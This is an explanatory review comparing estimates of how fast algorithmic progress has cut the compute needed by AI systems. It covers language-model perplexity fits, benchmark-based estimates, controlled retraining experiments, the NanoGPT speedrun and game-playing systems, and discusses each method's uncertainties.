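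The fit can't reliably separate the two kinds of progress. The best-fit values imply that nearly all the progress came from learning more from the same amount of text, but neither a nor b is statistically significantly different from zero. When the researchers refitted the equation to random resamples of the models, a higher value of one tended to come with a lower value of the other, while the combined rate was more stable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gains to parameters instead.

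### Eight months, and a sevenfold gain from the Transformer

The median halving time across the resamples was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A second method, which measured how long algorithms take to reduce the error as much as doubling the compute would, gave 8.6 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation. They judged each by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the equation to all the models but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every model. The ten best variants together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is wider because it also covers uncertainty about which equation is right.

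The study also tested whether progress had sped up, by allowing one rate before a given year and another after it. The later rate was much faster when the break was set at the start of 2017, but usually only slightly faster when it was set in other years from 2016 to 2020. The researchers didn't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, but they said their data could not reveal a modest one.

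"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates the Transformer's contribution by fitting a model in which every Transformer's error is lower than that of other models by the same percentage. The best estimate of that percentage is 4.6%. Under the fitted exponents, doubling compute reduces the error by only about 1.7%, so matching the Transformer's improvement would take nearly three doublings. Calculated directly, the compute saving is 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, a 7.2× saving equals almost two years of progress.

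The 7.2× figure is much lower than the 61× from translation partly because it covers less. The comparison with Seq2Seq includes everything that improved between 2014 and 2017, while the fit controls for publication date and counts only the remaining advantage of Transformers. The comparison with GNMT, which was less than a year older than the Transformer, gives a saving of 9×, close to the fitted figure.

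### Why the conference version has a wider interval

The numbers above come from the preprint of March 2024. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year still gives about 8 months in its abstract, but the interval there changed from 5 to 14 months to 2 to 22 months. Many of the underlying figures changed too:

| Estimate | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
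| Several equations together | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Saving from the Transformer | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×) | 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×) |
| Saving from the Chinchilla scaling law | 1.75× to 4× | 1.25× to 1.6× |

The interval widened mainly because the preprint's abstract gives it for the preferred equation alone, while the conference abstract gives it for several equations together. That combined interval was already wide in the preprint. If Ho and colleagues had kept to the preferred equation, the conference abstract would have reported 6 months, with an interval of about 3 to 11 months.

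The conference version also combined more equations than the preprint, which used only the ten best variants. It included all those in its main comparison, even some that predicted the data less well. Ho also says in the later article for Epoch AI that updated data widened the interval. That effect seems small for the preferred equation, where the interval's upper limit is 3.4 times its lower limit in the conference version and 3.2 times in the preprint.

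The change from 95% to 90% can't explain the difference, because a lower confidence level makes an interval narrower. The conference version also labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months inconsistently, as a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix but as a 95% interval in the main text. The legend of its main chart appears to swap the medians of 6.1 and 7.5 months. An online summary by Ho and colleagues still gives 5 to 14 months.

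The last row of the table shows how much the estimated value of a single innovation could change. The Chinchilla law led developers to train smaller models on more text for the same compute. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, this was worth 6 to 16 months of progress by the preprint's figures, but only 3 to 5 months by the revised ones.

### What the data can support

According to both versions, algorithms from 2014 would have needed 22,000 times as much compute to match those from 2023. That is 14.4 halvings over nine years, or one every 7.5 months. The 22,000× figure is extremely sensitive to the halving time. It would be about 7,400× with the preprint's 8.4 months and over 200,000× with the 6.1 months of the revised preferred equation. The ends of the wide interval, 22.5 and 1.7 months, give 28× and more than 10¹⁹×. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the shortest halving times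 in that interval.

The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation from the equation, as no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000×. This doesn't refute the estimate, because observing such a saving would require an early model that used enormous amounts of compute, which researchers are unlikely to have trained. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× at small scale, and argue that much of the rest depends on scale.

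The researchers also estimated halving times without the assumed equation, by drawing frontier lines through models with similar perplexity. In the preprint, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from the same year, and 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher. The conference version omits GPT-2 and Gopher, reports 11.7 months for Megatron-LM, and adds ALiBi, a Transformer variant, at 16.6 months.

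Both remaining lines show slower progress than the headline halving time of 8 months, although they fall within its wide interval. They rest on few models and only a few years, so they are weak evidence of a slower rate. Still, if the compute needed had halved every 12 to 17 months throughout the nine years, it would have fallen by a factor of roughly 80 to 500.

The equation has the advantage of using far more models, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge the usual difficulty of separating the effects of date and size. They also could not determine from their data what form progress took, because equations in which α and β change over time predicted the results nearly as well as their preferred one, in which both stay constant.

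Removing the Transformers leaves 127 models, a little over half the dataset, and should show whether the trend depends on that one invention. The preprint reports a halving time of 8.8 months for this group, almost the same as for all the models, but with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. The conference version gives only a 90% interval, of −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means newer methods needed more compute than older ones.

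These intervals are hard to interpret because the halving time is the inverse of a rate. A rate slightly above zero gives a very long positive halving time, a rate slightly below zero gives a very long negative one, and a halving time near zero means extremely fast progress. An interval for the rate would have been clearer. The data without Transformers are compatible with fast progress, slow progress or none, so the median of 8.8 months is only weak evidence that the trend existed before 2017.

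### Better text and easier tests

Better training text can also lower a model's perplexity. The equation counts this as algorithmic progress because D measures only the amount of text. Ho and colleagues say that their estimate includes improvements in data quality and that their method can't separate these from better algorithms.

In one example from the conference version, a group rebuilding a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters added Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to its training text while keeping the total amount fixed. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress lowers perplexity by around 10% a year, so this fall is equivalent to nearly four years of progress. Much of the fall probably came from the new text's similarity to the test, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

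Changes in how researchers prepare text can have similar effects. Splitting words into fragments reduced one older network's perplexity by about 30% with no other change to its design. Reversing some of WikiText-103's unusual formatting gave about a 10% improvement. Ho and colleagues expect most such differences to add noise, but say the move to word fragments may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models. When they included vocabulary size in the equation, the halving time changed little, from 8.4 to 8.0 months in the preprint and from 6.1 to 5.5 months in the conference version.

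Newer models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that the yearly reduction in error from longer context was equal to 10 to 60% of the reduction from all algorithmic progress. This may reasonably count as progress, since handling long passages required better algorithms, but some models may have scored better only because their testers let them see more text.

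The estimate also covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training that makes a model better at following instructions or solving problems, and methods such as prompting it to reason step by step.

### Whitfill's criticism

Whitfill found an error in the study's code, but according to Epoch AI, this "didn't change the numbers very much". Whitfill's argument about selection bias is more serious. It also applies to the ImageNet fit, but Whitfill directs it mainly at this study, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date.

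Suppose, for example, that two companies release models in the same year. One company's methods get twice as much from each token, so its model reaches the same perplexity as the other's with half as much text. An analyst who assumes that the two companies' methods are equally good will conclude from this that more text hardly helps. If models have improved over the years while their training text grew, the analyst will then give too much of the credit to better algorithms.

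The error is in the opposite direction if companies with better methods also use more text. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible. A company with good engineers may have both better methods and larger datasets, while a company already ahead has less reason to pay for a larger dataset.

To find the direction of the error, Whitfill compared the β of 0.04 from the fit by Ho and colleagues with the value of about 0.37 found in experiments that varied the amount of text while keeping the algorithm fixed. The rate of progress in using text is b divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the rate about nine times lower. The amount of text needed would then halve every seven years instead of every nine months.

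If the entire estimated rate of compute savings were nine times too high, algorithms would have cut the compute needed by only about 3× between 2014 and 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the translation results, in which the Transformer needed a ninth of the compute of a system from the year before. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

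One likely reason is that the experiments measured how quickly the error falls towards a minimum above zero, while the main fit by Ho and colleagues has no such minimum. A power law fitted to the total error, including that minimum, can have a much smaller exponent. Ho and colleagues doubted this explanation because adding a minimum to their equation barely changed the exponents. They thought it more likely that most of their models fell in a range of sizes where scaling laws with quite different exponents look similar. Under either explanation, the low value of β is only weak evidence of the bias that Whitfill describes.

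In the article for Epoch AI, Ho concedes most of the point and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold each year, because several estimation methods point to rates in that range. This is a partial answer at best, because the estimates Ho compares all rely on records of existing models, and Whitfill argues that almost any such estimate can have the same bias. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where a developer's compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

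### The 2025 re-estimate

A few months later, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made a new estimate that avoids part of the problem, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used time horizons from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead of refitting the perplexity data. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people.

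Their method resembles the rating residual for chess, because it subtracts the contribution of physical compute from the total improvement:

rate of algorithmic progress = (growth rate of time horizon / γ) − growth rate of training compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use essentially the same algorithms, so differences in the quality of developers' methods can't distort γ as they might distort β.

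The estimated γ is about 0.45, meaning that time horizons grew 0.45 times as fast as effective compute. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year, so effective compute grew at a rate of about 2.6 a year. Physical compute grew about fourfold a year, and algorithms supplied the remaining 1.27 of the growth rate. The algorithmic gain is equivalent to an annual factor of 3.5, or a halving time of 6.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 12.5 months.

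Whitfill and colleagues say the result closely matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The match doesn't support Whitfill's earlier guess that progress might be nine times slower. It also doesn't confirm the perplexity estimate, because the new figure measures success at software tasks between 2019 and 2025 and includes gains from training done after pre-training.

The estimate also depends heavily on γ. If γ were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the halving time would rise from 6.6 months to about 10. The value of γ comes from only two model families, Qwen and Llama, and Whitfill and colleagues warn that it may not hold for others. They inferred the Qwen time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. In both families, the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off somewhat in the largest models.

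## Language models: general benchmark scores and controlled retraining

A language model's perplexity on old Wikipedia and newspaper articles poorly predicts how well it writes software or solves mathematical problems. Estimates based on perplexity also leave out post-training (any training done after pre-training). Whitfill and colleagues avoided both problems by using the length of software tasks that models can complete. Other researchers have combined many benchmarks into one score, because any single benchmark is informative for only a few years. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, while recent models would all score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

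Combined benchmark scores suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 2 to 5 months, compared with about 8 months when performance is measured by text prediction. Controlled retraining suggests much slower progress, with halving times of 10 to 18 months.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It assumes that

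score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ImageNet equation. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If α is 2, a model half a point more capable scores 73%. Many models have taken both older and newer tests, which lets the fit place models from different years on one scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

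A second equation relates capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model's score rises with compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share training methods. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.116 points, to the score. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 points a year, the same gain as doubling compute about 2.5 times. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell about 6× a year, halving every 4.7 months.

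This result depends heavily on k, and each family contains only four models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The Llama 3.1 family gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20× a year, or a halving time of 2.8 months. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1× (no progress) to 50× a year. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

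They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Compute saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, following the most capable models (main estimate) | 6× | 4.7 months |
| k from Llama families, following the models with the highest b | 9× | 3.8 months |
| k from all models, ignoring date | 2.7× to 3.5× | 6.6 to 8.4 months |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 2.8 months |
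| Lines through the cheapest models, median | 10× | 3.6 months |

Estimating k from all models makes algorithmic progress look slow. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line through all of them attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. Adding the date to the equation lowers k from 0.22 to about 0.12 and raises the estimated saving to 20× a year. The effects of date and compute were also hard to separate in the fits for ImageNet and perplexity.

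### How a few models can produce absurd rates

For the last row of the table, the researchers grouped models whose capabilities lay within 0.3 points of each other. In each group, they fitted a line through the models that had used less compute than any earlier model in the group. The ten lines gave savings of 2× to 400× a year, or halving times of 12 months to six weeks. The two steepest lines, at 300× and 400×, cover overlapping ranges of capability, so they may reflect many of the same models.

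A very short interval can produce an absurdly high annual rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that saving recurred every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The researchers warn against reading such a difference as algorithmic progress. The two companies had simply used different amounts of compute to reach a similar level at about the same time.

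MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, relies mainly on this kind of line. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher drew one line for each of several index scores. At the median slope, the compute needed falls 16× a year, halving every 3 months. A weighted mean of the slopes gives about 60× a year, halving every 2 months.

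The mean is much higher than the median largely because of one line, for an index score of 45, where the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. The line begins in February 2025 with Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute, and ends less than seven months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute about a week after Grok 3, too soon for new research to explain the difference. Without this line, the weighted mean would be about 25-fold a year, a halving time of 2.6 months. If only Grok 3 were removed, the line's remaining models would still imply a fall of about 3,000-fold a year.

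Scher describes these rates as catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Catching up may be easier than reaching a new capability first, because later developers know the result is possible and can train their models on the outputs of earlier ones. The first systems to reach a new level may also have used more compute than necessary, as OpenAI Five did.

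Higher running costs may also offset some of the saving in training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with about a tenth of the training compute, which gives a halving time of 2.3 months. But the newer model cost more to run because it reasons at length before answering and so produced many more tokens.

Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. That is a halving time of 2.8 months, with a range from about seven weeks to a year.

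### Retraining Transformers and LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of network themselves, so their results don't depend on how much compute companies chose to use. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was a leading design for text before 2017. They trained both on the same web text, using Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters.

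In the original version of the paper, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the loss of a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, its advantage was 26×. A revised version gives 7.9× and 29×. The revised fits are

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the assumed minimum loss for any model. The Transformer's loss above that minimum shrinks faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. At equal loss, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

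Most other innovations saved little, and their savings didn't grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later changes: a newer activation function, a different way of rescaling signals, a newer way of encoding word positions and a newer learning-rate schedule. Separate tests suggested that these changes together should cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, but the measured factor was only 1.33. The researchers' explanation is that an old component can do badly in a network designed around newer ones, so separate tests exaggerate the value of its replacement.

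The second change whose benefit depends on scale is the switch from a 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla law for dividing compute between parameters and training text. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the compute saving instead of training models. Their formula gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ operations, about 1.9× at 10²¹ and about 7× at 10²³.

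They estimated overall progress by extrapolating these savings along the growth in compute of notable models. They also included a further 2× saving for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token. The original paper gives a total saving of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23× a year, with a halving time of 10 months. The revised total is 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, with a halving time of 11 months. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for nearly 90% of the halvings.

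### Progress from scaling up old inventions

Most of the measured progress may therefore come from developers using more compute with two existing ideas, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. Suppose nobody improved language-model algorithms after the mixture-of-experts Transformer, but compute budgets kept growing at their historical rate of about 4.2× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency measured against an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year, a halving time of 17 months, but a developer with a fixed compute budget would gain nothing.

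Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, at least 100,000 times beyond the measurements. Small errors in the exponents could therefore have a large effect on the total. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the revised total would range from 485×, with a halving time of 15 months, to 35,860×, with a halving time of 9 months. If the coefficients stayed fixed instead, the total could be as low as 17× or as high as 2.16 million. This second range is less realistic, because changing the exponents this way also changes the predicted losses at scales where the researchers had measurements.

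Better tuning of the LSTM could also narrow its gap with the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues improved on the historical LSTM recipe by removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. This lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few have studied how best to scale LSTMs.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two other experiments, which give mixed support. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, in models of speech. Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer, and found little difference in how quickly they improved with more data. The Transformer's growing advantage at small scale seems well supported, but the size of that advantage at 10²³ operations is uncertain.

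### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, provides another controlled comparison. According to METR, contestants race to train a language model on eight H100 processors until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27. Contestants may change the network's design, the optimizer and the software, but the hardware and target stay fixed. In the main contest, the model can use about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

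The NanoGPT speedrun started at about 45 minutes in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that level until July, and then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds in about three months. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds from May 2026. It beat the previous record by only 0.6 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments.

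| Period | Change in the record | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 2 months |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | 3 minutes to 81.2 seconds | 14 months |
| May 2024 to May 2026 | 45 minutes to 81.2 seconds | 4.7 months |

Progress was much faster in the first months, as in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contests, because contestants were removing known inefficiencies. METR found that nearly all the early records borrowed or adapted existing techniques, while later contestants increasingly had to invent their own. The 14-month figure is therefore a better guide to the pace of new ideas at this scale.

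AI systems now set some of the records. METR (2026) counts four recent ones from AI agents as of April, and Wang (2026) reports a time of 77.34 seconds from an AI research project in June. With that result included, the halving time since January 2025 is still about 14 months. In METR's own tests, the AI models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved a record from March 2026 by about 1.5% and 1%, equivalent to only one or two typical human contributions.

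Training time and training compute fell together in this contest, though the two usually differ. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI systems to estimate how many operations each record took. Changes that saved time without saving operations, such as keeping the processors busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, because the starting code already used its hardware well. Nearly all of the remaining 30× came from using fewer operations.

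Gundlach counts this 30× gain from 2019, when GPT-2 appeared, because the contest began with a model much like GPT-2 in design. Over seven years, that is about 1.6× a year, with a halving time of 17 months. The calculation holds data and model size fixed. Using only the contest's own two years would give a halving time of less than 5 months, but would count several years of published research as if it all happened since 2024.

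The scaling experiments give nearly the same rate as the speedrun trend at a similar scale, with a 155-fold saving from 2012 to 2023, or 1.58× a year, at about 10¹⁸ operations. Gundlach calls the match "suspiciously close". The two estimates agree less well over the years that both cover, 2019 to 2023, when the experiments give a total saving of 2.85× and the speedrun trend gives 6.77×. Some speedrun techniques may work only for small models, and the experiments may have missed useful innovations.

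The speedrun shows little sign of savings that grow with scale. Its techniques work about as well in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as in one with 124 million, and perhaps slightly better in the small one. This is consistent with the results for LSTMs, because every speedrun entry is a Transformer.

### What could explain the gap

Even at the scale of leading models, the original retraining estimate is 2.23× a year, compared with 6× from benchmark scores. Other sources of progress would have to multiply the retraining estimate by 2.7 to close the gap. The retraining experiments leave out post-training and don't test better data, so both are obvious candidates.

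In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho argues that much of the progress probably comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gap that large. Over the same period, developers moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected, processed and often AI-generated text. Ho also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms.

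Gundlach gives data a smaller role. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of selected educational text. OpenAI had used about 100 billion, by Karpathy's account. But OpenAI had repeated the same text many times and hadn't chosen the best balance of text and parameters. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, with the amount of text held fixed, cut the compute needed by about 2 to 4× over the period. Counting both better data and better use of it multiplies the speedrun's 30× by about 10, for a total of 300× over seven years. That is about 2.2× a year, or a halving time of 10 months.

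Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can also make progress look faster. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% doesn't include training BERT itself, so it applies only to a developer who already has BERT. The Rosetta Stone estimate is 6× a year without models thought to be distilled and about 5× with them, so distillation may not explain the gap. However, companies often don't disclose whether they used it.

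Post-training has probably contributed a large efficiency gain. Ho and Berg (cited by Gundlach and colleagues) estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as 10 times more pre-training compute would have. That equals 3.3 halvings of the pre-training compute needed, but reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question. Few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody has a reliable trend for it.

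Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report with ones they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 points higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about one doubling of compute at the average k. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that such training has distorted the trend.

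Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the core algorithms have improved slowly. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen training settings, they have cut the compute needed by less than 10× since 2018, a halving time of more than two years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, its engineers' work to keep them as busy as before might count as algorithmic progress, even though the result also appears as growth in compute.

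Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Karpathy that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. This 600-fold reduction, a halving every 9 months, includes cheaper hardware. Byrnes suggests that it could consist of 6× from hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from better data. If these guesses are right, algorithms and data cut the number of operations 40-fold, halving it every 16 months.

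Ho's best guess, counting all training compute and including post-training, is progress of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 3.6 months, with a range from about 2 months to a year. The high central figure relies mostly on benchmark scores, and the low end of the interval is close to the retraining results. No newer estimate seems to have replaced either approach, although Gundlach's work on the speedrun and the revised LSTM experiments both suggest slower algorithmic progress.

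### Prices for using models

The price of running finished models has also fallen quickly, but it doesn't measure the compute needed for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that algorithms made models about 3× cheaper to run each year at the same quality, a halving time of 7.6 months. This estimate excludes the effect of cheaper hardware, and it uses only open models to limit the effect of competition on prices. Byrnes attributes most of the gain to distillation, which lets small models do work that once needed large ones. Epoch AI's estimates of the fall in price per token are larger and include the effect of cheaper hardware. At three levels of capability, the price fell 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year, which gives halving times from about 4 months down to 5 weeks.

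## Whether games improved faster under the same method and period

Most of the difference between games and other tasks disappears when estimates share a method and cover similar years. Most of the very short halving times come from games, but those estimates also cover short periods and compare only two systems.

The table lists the main estimates, with halving times in months. "Published" means the source gives a halving time or an annual rate, and "derived" means the halving time follows from other numbers in the source. An asterisk marks a statistical interval. The other ranges show only how much the result changes under different assumptions.

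| Task | Source | Years | Resource | Method | Halving time | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating lists | Grace | about 1970–2013 | Search compute | Rating residual | 29 to 36 | 10 to 82 | Derived |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 and 13 | *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | 2013–2021 | Search compute | Old engine rerun | 19 | 19 to 20 | Derived |
| Chess, Stockfish ratings | *Estimating Idea Production* | 2013–2024 | Search compute | Rating gains on equal hardware | 19 | 13 to 19 | Derived |
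| Chess, Stockfish 14 and 17 | *Useful data* | 2021–2024 | Search compute | Old engine rerun | 9 to 15 | – | Derived |
| Go, ratings | Grace | about 1983–2013 | Search compute | Rating residual | 12 to 24 | 5 to 24 | Derived |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | Hernandez and Brown | 2017–2018 | Training compute | Pairwise | 4 | 2.4 to 12, or no saving | Published |
| Go, older programs to KataGo | Wu | 2017–2019 | Training compute | Pairwise | 2.5 to 5.5 | – | Derived |
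| Go, KataGo's techniques | Wu | 2017–2019 | Training compute | Controlled retraining | 4.4 to 5.6 | 4.4 to 10 | Derived |
| Dota 2 | Hernandez and Brown | 2019 | Training compute | Pairwise | 0.8 | 0.8 to 4.5 | Published |
| Atari, four targets | Dorner | 2015–2020 | Frames | Frontier line | 10 to 18 | 1 to 43 | Published |
| Atari, DQN to BBF | Schwarzer and colleagues | 2015–2023 | Frames | Pairwise | 11 to 14 | – | Derived |
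| Atari, Agent57 to MEME | Kapturowski and colleagues | 2020–2022 | Frames | Pairwise | 4 | 4 to 6 | Derived |
| Poker, Baby Tartanian8 to Modicum | Brown and colleagues | 2016–2018 | Core hours | Pairwise | 2.4 | 2.4 to 8.5, or no saving | Derived |
| Poker, CFR to CFR+ | Tammelin and colleagues | 2007–2014 | Rounds of self-play | Old method rerun | 25 | under 17 to 32 | Derived |
| ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Training compute | Retraining and frontier line | 16 | 15 to 24 | Published |
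| ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | 2015–2019 | Training compute | Pairwise | 17 | 14 to 17 | Published |
| ImageNet, 124 models | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Training compute | Fitted scaling model | 9 | 4 to 25* | Published |
| CIFAR-10 | Jordan | 2019–2024 | Time on one chip | Contest record | 36 | – | Derived |
| Translation, Seq2Seq to Transformer | Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | Training compute | Pairwise | 6 | 5 to 7 | Published |
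| Translation, GNMT to Transformer | Hernandez and Brown | 2016–2017 | Training compute | Pairwise | 4 | 3 to 4 | Published |
| Text prediction, 231 models | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute | Fitted scaling model | 8 | 5 to 14*, later 2 to 22* | Published |
| Text prediction, similar perplexity | Ho and colleagues | 2019–2023 | Training compute | Frontier line | 6 to 15 | – | Published |
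| Text prediction, LSTM to Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute | Controlled retraining, extrapolated | 10 to 11 | 9 to 15 | Published |
| Text prediction, NanoGPT speedrun | Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Training compute | Contest record | 17 | 5 to 17 | Published |
| Software tasks | Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Training compute | Total progress minus compute growth | 6.6 | 2.3 to 12.5* | Published |
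| Combined benchmarks | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | to 2025 | Training compute | Total progress minus compute growth | 4.7 | 2 to no progress* | Published |
| Combined benchmarks, cheapest models | MIRI | 2023–2025 | Training compute | Frontier lines | 2 to 3 | – | Published |

The length of the period predicts the halving time better than the subject does. Every halving time below 4 months comes from an estimate covering three years or less, and every estimate covering seven years or more gives a halving time of about 8 months or longer. Among the estimates covering seven years or more, halving times range from 11 to 36 months for games and from 8 to 17 months for vision and language. These estimates give no sign that games improved faster, though they don't prove that games improved more slowly, because the game estimates mostly measure search compute or frames.

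### Earlier comparisons across fields

Ho and colleagues plot their language estimate alongside earlier estimates for other kinds of software. They conclude that better algorithms often double effective compute every one to two years, and that progress in language is comparable to that in other fields, perhaps at the faster end. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that progress is faster in language than in other software domains.

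The chart gives every estimate as a doubling time of effective compute, but the underlying studies measured different things. The solver studies timed old and new software on fixed problems. A survey of general algorithms gives different rates for different problem sizes, from a thousand items to a billion. Dorner's rates, which Ho and colleagues also use for comparison, are based on frame counts. The chart shows that many fields improved at broadly similar speeds, but it can't be used to rank fields whose estimates differ by a factor of two.

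Other comparisons are even less like-for-like. In the blog version of the ImageNet study, OpenAI mentions efficiency doublings every 10 months in DNA sequencing, two years in transistor density and six years in solar energy. None of these figures isolates the effect of better algorithms. Lu compares ImageNet's 16-month halving time with a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a language model over two years, which is a halving time of 3 months, but warns that the two are "not directly comparable".

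*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, says the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls by 3× to 60× a year, which means it halves every 7.6 months at the low end and every 2 months at the high end. The low end is based on predicting fixed texts up to 2023 and the high end on matching recent models' benchmark scores, so part of the range reflects different targets and years.

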